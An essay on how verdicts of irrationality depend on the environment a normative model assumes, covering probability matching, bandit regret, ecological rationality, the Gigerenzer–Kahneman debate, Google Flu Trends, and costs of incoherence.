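# Judging AI agents irrational against normative models that assume the wrong environment

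## What a charge of irrationality assumes

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists judge decisions by comparing them with a normative model, which specifies what an agent should believe or choose given its goal, information and environment. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. When its behaviour departs systematically from the model, researchers call the agent biased, and often irrational. The models they use most come from logic, probability theory and expected utility theory, under which an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total.

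An agent's environment is the process that produces its observations and rewards, including any other agents in it. The best strategy for an unchanging environment may do poorly when the odds shift from week to week or when rivals all pursue the most rewarding options. A researcher who judges an agent by the correct answer for a different environment can therefore mistake sound choices for irrational ones or overlook real errors.

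### The parts of a verdict

*The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) describes what Baron, a psychologist, takes to be the standard view in his field. Researchers want to improve judgments, so they need criteria for good ones, which normative models supply. For a guess at a city's population, the model is the right answer. For a forecaster who gives many events an 80% chance, the model requires that about 80% of them happen. For a choice, the model may be a principle such as dominance, which requires choosing A over B if A is better in some respects and worse in none.

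Most norms take more computing than that, and working through the computation reveals their assumptions. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds before reading the sketch by a factor that measures how strongly the sketch favours one profession. This factor is the same for both sets of participants, so it cancels in the ratio of their odds, which should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = (7/3)², or about 5.44. The two sets gave essentially the same probabilities.

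The figure of 5.44 depends on a goal (accurate probabilities), information (the sketch and the stated proportions) and an environment (a random draw from the group). If the experimenters had picked the sketches by hand, the proportions of 70 and 30 would no longer determine the starting odds, and a participant who ignored them might have a good reason. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) point out in *On the study of statistical intuitions* that a response that contradicts an accepted rule is not always an error, because the subject may have misunderstood the question or the investigator may have misread the answer. They were concerned with communication between the two, but the same caution applies to the environment that the question describes.

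### Seventy and thirty

The running example is a much simpler task, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between a left and a right button. The left button pays on 70% of trials and the right one on 30%. Always choosing the left button is called maximising, and it earns 0.70 rewards per trial. Probability matching means choosing each button as often as it pays, so a matcher presses left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. The matcher earns only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 rewards per trial (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022, *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*).

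No mixture of the two buttons can do better than pressing left every time. If the agent presses left with probability q, its expected reward per trial is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which rises with q and is highest at q = 1. Matching (q = 0.7) yields more than tossing a coin (q = 0.5), which yields 0.50 per trial, but over 240 trials it yields about 29 fewer rewards than the 168 expected from always pressing left.

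People give up some of those rewards. Saldana and colleagues ran a 240-trial experiment in which participants earned money for correct choices. At first, participants chose the better option about 70% of the time. By the middle of the session they chose it significantly more than 70% of the time, but still not always, a pattern known as over-matching. Guinea baboons maximised on a closely matched task, which makes the human result look worse.

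That verdict assumes that 0.70 is the right standard, which depends on several conditions. One is that the probabilities stay fixed. If the right button might become the better one, pressing it occasionally is a way to find out whether it has. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* reports this argument for sampling options that have yielded less reward in the past.

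The trials must also be independent. A light that follows a repeating sequence of seven lefts and three rights comes on at the left 70% of the time, yet an agent that spots the sequence can predict every trial. Independence also fails if a reward stays in place until it is collected. Suppose each trial places a reward behind the right button with probability 0.3 unless one is already there. After four such draws without a press, the chance that a reward is there is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and the button is now worth pressing. The best policy then comes close to following the matching law, which divides choices in proportion to the rewards each option yields. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* warns against confusing this law with probability matching. In the plain 70/30 task, a maximiser satisfies the matching law but a probability matcher does not.

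The agent must be the only one taking the rewards, since an option that yields a reward 70% of the time for one visitor can yield very little for each of twenty. The agent must also know which button is better, that it will stay better, that the sequence has no hidden pattern, and that there are no rivals. Without this knowledge, it may eventually reach 0.70, but it cannot be sure of achieving that from the first trial.

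### How a departure came to count as a bias

Psychologists did not always read such results as signs of a defective mind. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, trace a quick reversal. In 1967 Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on people's intuitions about averages, correlations and probabilities, and concluded that probability theory and statistics gave a good first description of how people reason. They called man an "intuitive statistician". Seven years later Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people instead rely on a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which are generally quite useful but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors".

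One such heuristic is to judge how likely someone is to be a librarian by how closely he resembles the typical librarian. This works when resemblance and frequency go together, but it fails when farmers far outnumber librarians, because resemblance doesn't depend on how many people do each job. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme that grew from this work inferred the shortcuts from the errors, much as students of vision learn from optical illusions, so they needed errors that were regular. Baron gives the definition that the field settled on, which is that a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a normative model and not just the result of random error. By this definition, a person who overestimates distances whenever the air is hazy is biased, while one who misjudges them equally in both directions is only imprecise.

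The definition includes no separate test of the normative model. Any error in the model's assumptions about the environment therefore becomes part of the measured bias, and it looks systematic because the same error recurs on every trial. The programme's methods also gave the designer more control over the environment. Lejarraga and Hertwig analysed 604 experiments and conclude that after 1974 researchers mostly described situations to participants in words, whereas earlier experimenters had often let people learn the odds from experience. The text of a described problem and the designer's calculation define its environment. Critics of the programme have emphasised this, and some hold that a heuristic should be judged against the environment in which people use it.

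### Consistency and success

Normative models also differ in what they require of an agent. Norms of coherence require its beliefs and choices to be consistent with one another. Baron's example is a person who gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a competition and Y a 0.7 chance. Only one of them can win, so the two probabilities are inconsistent, and one can see this without knowing anything else about X, Y or the competition. The best-known norm of coherence is the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Kahneman and Tversky described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda to a large group of undergraduates, and 86% of them judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

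Norms of success concern whether the agent does well. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who first distinguished coherence from correspondence, used "correspondence" to mean the accuracy of judgments when compared with the facts. Later writers extended the term to cover speed, economy of effort and even biological fitness. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, thinks this caused confusion and proposes a plainer contrast between following the relevant rule of rationality and achieving the agent's goal.

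An agent can pass a test of coherence and fail a test of performance, or the reverse. Someone who is convinced that the right-hand button pays more, and therefore always presses it, is coherent but earns only 0.30 per trial. For the reverse case, Polonioli cites work on heuristics that break standard rules of consistent choice and still outperform strategies that obey them.

Norms of coherence depend less on the environment than norms of success do. The conjunction rule holds in every possible world, so a changing environment can't excuse a violation, though participants may not have taken "probable" in the mathematical sense. A norm of success always needs an environment, because no result is good in all of them. Both kinds of norm can apply in the 70/30 task. A matcher who knows the odds, wants rewards and accepts that the trials are independent is choosing against its own aims, which is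 a failure of coherence. If the same matcher suspects a pattern, its choices may be coherent, and a critic has to object that it earns too little or had no good reason for the suspicion.

### Four environments

"The environment" can mean several things in an argument about rationality. The stated environment is the one the test's designer writes down or assumes when computing the correct answer. The actual environment is where the agent acts, in the test or in use. The formative environment is the one that shaped the agent through evolution, learning or training. The believed environment is the one the agent has reason to think it is in, given what it has seen and been told.

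All four environments can differ within a single laboratory session. For example, a fisherwoman might take part in a 70/30 experiment. In the stated environment, which the experimenter's calculation assumes, the trials are independent, and the left button has a constant 0.7 chance of winning, with the right button winning whenever the left does not. In the actual environment, the trials are not independent. The programmer wanted exact proportions, so the software shuffles blocks of ten trials, each with seven wins for the left and three for the right. Once the left has won seven times in a block, the right wins every remaining trial in it. The woman's formative environment is the waters where she learned her trade, where the fish moved about and a poor spot could become a good one within weeks. Her believed environment is a repeating sequence, which she has reason to expect because the person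 who recruited her said that the study was about how people detect patterns.

Each of the four supports a different standard. In the stated environment, she should press left every time and expect 7 rewards out of 10. In the actual one, a player who knew about the blocks could keep count and always press the button with more wins left in the block, averaging about 7.47 out of 10. The experimenter's correct answer is therefore a mistake in the experiment the software actually runs. Out of professional habit, she would return to the right-hand button now and then to see whether it had improved. Given what the recruiter told her, it is sensible to spend some early trials testing guesses about a sequence, but less sensible to continue after the guesses have failed two hundred times.

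These differences matter in real experiments too. Saldana and colleagues note that fixed reward probabilities and sequences of entirely random, independent outcomes are rare in real life, so matching could be a sophisticated response applied in the wrong place. *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* reports a stronger suggestion about the formative environment from the psychologist Charles Gallistel, that matching may be a "hard-wired" policy that keeps an agent sampling all its options in a world that changes. As for the believed environment, Saldana and colleagues list earlier experiments in which people maximised more once the experimenters told or showed them that the sequence was random. This is some evidence against a purely hard-wired account, since a fixed policy should not respond to an instruction.

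Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have a formative environment, since they acquire their dispositions in training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, argue that these models look irrational because researchers evaluate them by measures that differ from their training goals, not because they fail at those goals. This explains where the behaviour comes from but does not settle whether it excuses the behaviour, particularly for someone who wants to rely on the model's decisions.

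### Bandit problems and regret

The assumption that the agent already knows the odds is the easiest to drop. The standard way to do this in mathematics is to pose a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards in which the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because the agent is like a gambler deciding which of several machines to play next. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces the problem to a 1952 paper by Herbert Robbins. The gambler has to balance exploration, trying machines to learn what they pay, against exploitation, playing the one that looks best so far. The usual 70/30 experiment is easier because exactly one button wins on each trial, so a wrong guess reveals that the other button would have won.

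Raw winnings do not show how well the gambler played, since the machines may all have been poor. Theorists therefore measure regret. In the general form that Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, give, the regret after T trials is

Regret(T) = Benchmark(T) − (expected total reward of the agent over T trials).

When the probabilities are fixed, the benchmark is what the agent would earn by always playing the best option. For the 70/30 pair, that is 0.70T over T rounds. The matcher earns 0.58T, so its regret is 0.12T, which grows linearly with the number of rounds.

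A good learner also has some regret, because it must try the worse machine a few times to find out that it is worse. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* gives the classic result that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T. For two independent machines that pay 70% and 30% of the time, the bound is roughly 1.2 × ln T when T is large. Over 1,000 trials that is about 8 lost rewards, against 120 for the matcher, though the 8 is only a guide because the bound is exact only in the limit. A short run of exploratory choices is therefore no evidence of irrationality in an agent that started out ignorant, but exploration that never tapers off is, as long as the world stays fixed.

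If the probabilities change, "the best option" becomes ambiguous. Suppose the left button gives a reward on 70% of trials in the first half of a session and 30% in the second, and the right button does the reverse. Choosing the same button throughout earns an average of 0.50 rewards per trial, while always choosing the button that is better at the time earns 0.70. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) calls these two benchmarks the static and the dynamic oracle, and notes that small regret against the static oracle does not guarantee small regret against the dynamic one. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) uses the dynamic oracle, so it defines regret as the reward lost compared with always choosing the option that was best at the time.

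Liu and colleagues show that this demanding comparison can fault an agent that does everything right. In their example, one option gives a reward 80% of the time. The other always gives a reward when a hidden switch is in one position and never does when it is in the other. In the extreme case, a fair coin resets the switch before every trial. The dynamic oracle can see the switch, so it takes the certain reward half the time and the 80% option otherwise, for an average of 0.90. No real agent can see or predict the switch, so the best available policy is to stay with the first option and average 0.80. Its regret stays at 0.10 per trial indefinitely because the benchmark, though it models the environment correctly, assumes information the agent cannot get.

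### Whose fault is the departure?

A gap between behaviour and benchmark can therefore come from a flaw in either the agent or the benchmark. A course page at Middlebury College summarises two broad attitudes to such gaps, which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West named. Meliorists blame human thinking and want to improve it. Panglossians hold that people are rational and that the normative model should change.

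Neither attitude works as a general policy. If researchers revised the norm every time someone departed from it, no behaviour could ever count as a mistake. Baron insists that normative models need a justification independent of observed behaviour, because a field that derives its norms from behaviour it assumes to be rational is likely to conclude that people are rational. Kahneman and Tversky warned against readings so strict that they treat reasonable answers as errors, and against readings so charitable that they "rationalize every response". But if researchers never revised the norm, any mistaken assumption in it would look like a defect in everyone who took the test.

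Two people who both earn 0.58 in the 70/30 task may deserve different verdicts if one knows the odds and matches anyway, while the other was told to look for a pattern and is still looking. Judging any such result therefore requires more than the score. We also have to determine which departures from the norm are faults of the agent and which are faults of the norm.

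## Ecological rationality and its critics

For three decades a group of psychologists has argued that when an agent is judged irrational, the norm is often at fault. Their view, ecological rationality, holds that a decision rule is rational to the extent that it achieves the agent's goals in a particular environment. They make three claims, which readers often conflate: norms must be relative to an environment, simple rules can predict better than complex ones when knowledge is limited, and incoherence need not harm the agent. Accepting one claim does not commit anyone to the others, so each needs its own evidence.

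### From bounded to ecological rationality

The view goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice". A house hunter who satisfices sets a standard and takes the first house that meets it. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, stress that Simon attributed satisficing to the nature of the task as well as to human limitations. Chess, for example, has an optimal sequence of moves, but no person or computer can find it. Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors, because explaining behaviour requires both.

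In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, recalls that two other camps later took over Simon's term "bounded rationality". Some economists used it to mean optimising under constraints, and researchers on biases used it to mean irrationality. Gigerenzer introduced "ecological rationality" in response, and has developed the idea since the 1990s with colleagues including Peter Todd and Ralph Hertwig. He calls himself a contestant in the dispute, not an observer, and his history reads like one side's account.

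In this tradition, a heuristic is a procedure that one could program. A baseball player trying to catch a ball that is already high in the air can fix his gaze on it, start running, and adjust his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. He will end up where the ball comes down without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. The condition that the ball is already high in the air is part of the theory, because researchers in this tradition try to specify where each heuristic works as well as how.

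They also limit where the standard norms apply. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known set of axioms, thought it applied only in "small worlds", where the agent knows every possible state and every consequence. Gigerenzer calls a small world with known probabilities a situation of risk, and one with unknown probabilities a situation of ambiguity. The 70/30 buttons involve risk for a player who knows the odds and ambiguity for one who does not. Gigerenzer reserves "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can list everything that might happen, and holds that no probability distribution makes sense there, even a subjective one. Many economists reject this last claim. Milton Friedman, for one, thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

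### Norms relative to an environment

The first claim rests on a short argument:

1. A norm of success ranks decision rules by how well they achieve the agent's goal.
2. How well a rule achieves a goal depends on the environment.
3. No rule does best in every environment.
4. So a verdict under such a norm holds only for the environment behind the calculation, and for others that would rank the rules in the same way.

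This argument is hard to fault. Swapping the payoffs of the two buttons turns the best policy into the worst, which shows that success depends on the environment and that no fixed choice wins everywhere. The argument applies to norms of success, not to the conjunction rule. It does not imply that every rule is best in some environment, or establish which environment to use.

People disagree about how the argument applies to particular experiments, such as the engineers and lawyers study. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that each sketch came from a random draw, but Gigerenzer points out that the experimenters had made the sketches up. In 1988, he and two colleagues repeated the study with a real urn, from which the participants drew for themselves, and neglect of the proportions largely disappeared. This result fits two explanations. The original participants may have doubted the random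 draw, in which case the norm assumed an environment they had little reason to believe in. Or drawing from an urn may make the proportions harder to overlook, in which case the original answers were mistakes.

Much of Gigerenzer's famous exchange with Kahneman and Tversky was about what "probable" means. On the frequentist view that many statisticians hold, probability theory applies to repeated events and not to whether one particular woman, Linda, is a bank teller. Gigerenzer argued that researchers should not judge people irrational by a rule that eminent statisticians would decline to apply. He also argued that ordinary speakers use "probable" for what is plausible or well supported. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement, the conjunction fallacy largely disappeared. Overconfidence also disappeared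 when researchers asked people how many of their last ten answers were correct, instead of how confident they were that a given answer was right.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgments of frequency are also subject to large, systematic biases. In a study they had published in 1983, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second number can't be smaller, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. Because both groups estimated counts, the error can't be explained by the meaning of "probable" or by a disputed theory of single events.

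Gigerenzer answered that he had never said frequency questions remove every illusion, and that he had proposed models of when such judgments are accurate. He also complained that "representativeness" and the rival programme's other heuristics were too vague to predict anything in particular. Kahneman and Tversky thought it "unwise" to insist on detailed process models. Gigerenzer reports that he and two colleagues found no systematic bias when they tried to replicate an older and equally famous study of people's judgments of how often letters occur in different positions. But the "ing" result is enough to refute any general claim that errors vanish once the question is fair. It does not refute the premises listed above, because none of them implies that people reason well.

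Stanovich and West (2000) raise a different objection in *Individual differences in reasoning*. They argue that researchers had looked too narrowly at the most common answer and should also ask who gives which answer. On many classic tasks, the ablest participants give the answer the experimenters consider correct. There would be no obvious reason for this if the experimenters' norm were wrong for the task and most participants were sensibly following a better one.

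*What intelligence tests miss*, published by the British Psychological Society, puts the correlations between intelligence and a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variation in scores. Scores on different reasoning tasks also correlate with one another. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing Stanovich's book *Who Is Rational?*, describes these correlations as modest but statistically very significant. They count against the idea that wrong answers are just momentary lapses.

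A defender of ecological rationality can reasonably answer that people who do well on intelligence tests are practised at setting aside what they know of the world and solving the problem as written. Their agreement with the experimenter is good evidence about the correct answer in the stated environment, but much weaker evidence that this environment is the one that matters. On the 70/30 task, an able participant who accepts that "the odds are fixed" and presses left every time has understood the instructions better than a matcher has, but we can't infer from this how either would do at a river where the fish move. Stanovich and West also treated ability as a fallible guide. On some base-rate problems, they found that the ablest participants were no more likely than others to give the textbook answer, and they took this as a sign that the textbook norm might be the wrong one.

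The critics' charge of Panglossianism fits Gigerenzer poorly, though it is fair against anyone who changes the norm after every bad result. He taught about 1,000 gynaecologists in continuing education courses and reports that about 80% of them could not work out what a positive mammogram implied about a woman's chance of having breast cancer. He counts that as a failure and thinks better training fixes it, since almost all of them understood after an hour with more intuitive figures. He disagrees with his critics about how much of the trouble comes from the way the information is presented.

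### When ignoring information helps

The second claim is statistical. For a given environment, it compares a simple rule with one that uses more information, and it relies on splitting the error of a prediction into parts. Let the quantity to predict be y = f + ε, where f is the predictable part and ε is random noise that averages zero. A rule learns from a sample of data and issues a prediction ŷ, which would have been different had the sample been different. Writing E for an average over samples and noise, the expected squared error is

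E[(y − ŷ)²] = (E[ŷ] − f)² + Var(ŷ) + Var(ε),

or bias² + variance + noise. To derive it, write y − ŷ as ε + (f − E[ŷ]) + (E[ŷ] − ŷ), square the sum and take the average. The cross terms drop out, because ε and E[ŷ] − ŷ both average zero and new noise is independent of the old sample.

"Bias" here means how far a rule's average prediction falls from the truth, not a cognitive bias. Variance measures how much the prediction depends on the sample used to fit the rule. No rule can reduce the noise.

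Suppose someone has four independent observations of a quantity with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 4, and wants to estimate μ. The sample mean has no bias and a variance of 4²/4 = 4, so its expected squared error is 4. Always guessing 0 has no variance but a bias of −μ, so its squared error is μ². Ignoring the data is therefore more accurate on average whenever |μ| < 2. For example, always guessing 0 has a squared error of 1 if μ is 1, and 9 if μ is 3. (Predicting a fifth observation adds 16 to both rules' expected errors because of noise, so the ranking stays the same.) More data narrow the range in which guessing 0 is better. With 16 observations, the sample mean's expected squared error is 1, so guessing 0 is better only when |μ| < 1.

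The claim holds in a given case only if three things are true. The error must split in this way, as it provably does for squared error. The complex rule must have high variance, as it usually does when it has many adjustable parameters and little data. And the simple rule's bias must be small enough not to cancel its advantage, which depends entirely on the environment.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials always fitted the sample better, but the error in predicting other days fell at first and then rose, and a fourth-degree polynomial predicted best. They then invented a location where the true pattern was a third-degree polynomial. A second-degree polynomial predicted better than a tenth-degree one there, even though only the tenth-degree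 one could match the true pattern.

Their best-known heuristic is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two objects scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities is larger. It checks cues in order of how often each has pointed to the right answer, stops at the first one on which the objects differ, and ignores the rest. If the best cue is having a top-division football team and only one city has one, the rule picks that city. Across 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression, even though it looked up only 2.4 cues per decision and regression used 7.7. Gigerenzer's group used to ask audiences to guess the outcome before showing them the results, and experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

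The rule can also lose, as Gigerenzer and Brighton show with two artificial environments. They compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that orders the cues by how well each works once the earlier ones have failed to decide. The simple version did better in an environment where every cue tracked the answer as closely as possible, but some cues separated the objects more often than others. It did worse in an environment where the cues were uncorrelated and no combination of later cues could outweigh an earlier one, even though its bias there was zero. In both cases, nearly all of the difference came from variance. An agent that uses take-the-best everywhere therefore needs some reason to think that its environment suits the rule.

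These results also don't count against probability theory. In the example with four observations, suppose that values of μ in this environment follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Averaged over that distribution, the sample mean and the lazy guess have the same error, 4. A Bayesian who knows the distribution halves the sample mean and gets an average error of 2. The lazy rule can beat an estimator that uses the data but no knowledge of the environment, but it doesn't beat this Bayesian on average. Gigerenzer would answer that such knowledge requires a stable world in which the past supplies reliable starting probabilities, and that people often have to decide without that stability.

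In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two traditions. They had a language model write thousands of everyday prediction problems, checked the problems' statistics against real data sets, and trained a neural network to solve them nearly optimally. In the generated function-learning problems, about 75% of the relationships were linear, mostly with positive slopes. People tend to expect such relationships in the laboratory. The network reproduced this tendency and others, and it predicted people's individual choices better than several established models across 15 experiments. This supports the view that some apparent biases are sensible expectations carried over from the environment that shaped them, but it doesn't settle whether they are sensible in the laboratory.

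### A one-number forecast against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated how many visits to doctors in the United States were related to influenza. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. In 2009 it missed the swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual winter season. The engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) recalls that in February 2013 *Nature* reported it was predicting more than double the official proportion of flu-related visits. Google closed the service in 2015, after two more updates.

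Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with the simplest forecast they could think of, that this week's proportion of flu-related visits will equal last week's. This "recency heuristic" uses one number and has no parameters to fit. Over all the weeks with Google predictions, from March 2007 to August 2015, the recency heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

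Katsikopoulos and colleagues give several reasons why a recency rule, which predicts that the flu rate will equal the most recently observed rate, outperformed Google Flu Trends. A model trained on years of winter flu predicts flu in winter, while the recency rule adjusts to a summer outbreak after a week. People also search for flu symptoms because they have read about flu in the news, so Google's search data changed with press coverage as well as with illness.

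In their results, fresh official data seem to have mattered more than the absence of parameters. They also tested a two-parameter regression, refitted weekly, that used the same single number from the week before, and it did about as well as the recency rule. Because the official figures get revised, they reran the comparison on the reports as first issued, for the weeks where these survive. The average errors were then 0.24 points for the regression, 0.27 for the recency rule and 0.42 for Google, which did worst in both comparisons.

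The economist Jennifer Castle (2021) makes a similar point in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, arguing that the contest conflates simplicity with adaptability. A constant mean plus noise is one of the simplest models, but it is generally useless for such data, and a highly complex model won a recent large forecasting competition. The recency rule does well because it recovers quickly when the average level jumps. Suppose the level shifts by δ and weekly noise has variance σ². A forecaster who keeps using the old mean has an expected squared error of σ² + δ² every week until someone notices the shift. From the week after the shift, the recency rule has an expected squared error of 2σ², because it copies last week's noise into this week's forecast. It therefore has the lower error only if the shift is larger than σ. In a steady period it does worse than a forecaster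 who knows the mean, and Castle adds that it cannot keep up with an epidemic that is growing exponentially.

In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept much of this. They say the question was always which situations suit simple models and which suit complex ones, not whether simple models are better. They also tested a version of the rule that adds 44% of the latest week's change to last week's figure, and it was only slightly more accurate. What remains of the second claim is sound and useful. Simple rules can outperform complex models, particularly when data are few or old data are no longer relevant. But this does not show that a person who used a simple rule in some experiment was right to do so.

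### Does incoherence cost anything?

The third claim is the most radical, since it concerns norms that seem to hold in every environment. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, published in 2016, argue roughly as follows:

1. Incoherence counts against an agent only if it leaves the agent worse off.
2. There is little evidence that it does, or that people fail to learn when it does.
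3. Some successful ways of behaving produce incoherent choices.
4. So coherence is not a universal standard of rationality.

The idea that only consequences matter is itself a normative claim, and no experiment could establish it. Arkes and colleagues do show that coherence is not enough for good judgment. Someone who assigns a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent, but a South African government that held a similar belief delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

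They looked for evidence that incoherence harms people by searching the literature for "money pumps". A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a little for each swap to a preferred option, can be kept trading in circles and paying forever. They found 107 articles on money pumps, but none demonstrated that a person had been exploited in this way. They also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate, and received ten suggestions. They judged only one of the new suggestions worth a closer look, a study of bets that violated the conjunction rule. They acknowledge that the lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to be worth measuring.

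Someone who would choose lottery ticket A over ticket B may still price A at $3 and B at $5. If she starts with $2, she can borrow $3 to buy B for $5, willingly swap it for A, and sell A back for $3, which repays her debt but leaves her with no ticket and no money. Of 1,036 articles on such preference reversals and the rule they break, four tested whether people lose money through them. In one of the four, 33% of choices were reversals at the start, but the rate halved after three rounds of these trades and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, reversals in one group dropped from 55 to 1 after three transactions.

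Arkes and colleagues find this reassuring because people learn. But the participants learned to be more coherent because they lost money, so the results could equally well support the traditional view that incoherence loses people money whenever someone can exploit it. How often that happens depends on the environment, and people who can exploit incoherence may be rare outside the laboratory.

Incoherent probabilities can also make forecasts less accurate, even if nobody exploits them. In the earlier example, a person gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a competition and Y a 0.7 chance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, these forecasts have a larger total squared error than forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55, whether X or Y wins.

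| What happens | Error of 0.6 and 0.7 | Error of 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| X wins | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| Y wins | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Neither wins | 0.850 | 0.505 |

The second pair does better whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is sure to be more accurate by this measure. The improvement can be tiny, and coherence alone does not make anyone accurate. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) surveyed economists about prostate cancer screening and found no link between the consistency of their beliefs and their accuracy. Arkes and colleagues add that the most consistent of the 125 respondents had the least accurate beliefs. This is one survey on one topic, but it suggests that researchers who want to know whether people judge well should measure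 accuracy directly.

The argument that successful behaviour can be incoherent rests on examples. In one, which Arkes and colleagues take from a paper by three biologists, an animal has to survive the winter. It uses one unit of energy per period and dies if its reserves reach zero. It can forage in three places. Place A yields two units 50% of the time and has no predators. B yields two units 55% of the time and C 75% of the time, both with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. When reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal's best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C, which violates transitivity.

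The animal's preferences form a cycle because its future options depend on which pair it is offered. If its future options were the same in all three comparisons, each place would have a single value at a given level of reserves, and the preferences could not form a cycle. An animal that can always fall back on C can stay safe at A until its reserves run low, because C restores them quickly, at half a unit per period on average. B restores only a tenth of a unit, so an animal with only A and B has to start building up its reserves much earlier. A with C available later is therefore a different option from A with B available later, and the apparent incoherence disappears once we describe the options fully.

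The economist Amartya Sen's example of the polite guest works in the same way. The guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken an apple if there had been two, so adding a third option appears to reverse his preference. But at a dinner party, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. In both examples, the agent is coherent and only looks incoherent because the observer has left a relevant part of the environment out of the description. The examples are therefore good illustrations of the claim that norms need an environment, but weak evidence that incoherence is harmless.

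### How much the two sides disagree

The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop, who named the "rationality wars" in 2002, thought the two sides agreed about most things. By Gigerenzer's account, they argued that one side sees the glass of human rationality as half empty and the other as half full. They have a point. *Reason and Rationality* describes a widely discussed reading of the bias experiments with "bleak implications", on which ordinary people lack the competence for a wide range of reasoning tasks. But Tversky and Kahneman themselves made a milder claim, calling heuristics generally useful, and Gigerenzer says nobody disputes that people make poor decisions.

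He still rejects the reconciliation. He replies that the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning, and that counting errors cannot settle it until the two sides agree on what an error is. That seems right for the Linda problem, where the two sides applied different standards to the same answers. It is less clear that they disagree in principle about environments. Kahneman and Tversky had already granted in 1982 that the investigator may be the one who is mistaken. A critic who accepts this has no reason to deny that applying a norm computed for the wrong environment leads to the wrong verdict.

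The argument about wrong environments needs only that idea. For example, a player might return to the right-hand button now and then because the odds may have changed. Her policy need not be simple, since the best way to learn in a changing world can take a great deal of calculation, so her defence does not depend on whether simple rules beat complex ones. It also does not depend on whether incoherence is harmless, because her choices may be fully coherent with her beliefs about the buttons. It does require evidence that the odds really might change, or that she had good reason to think so, and a calculation showing that some return visits are then worthwhile.

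## When the benchmark assumes an unchanging world

Whether it is worth returning to the worse button depends on how the environment changes, so pointing out that it changes is not enough to justify returning.

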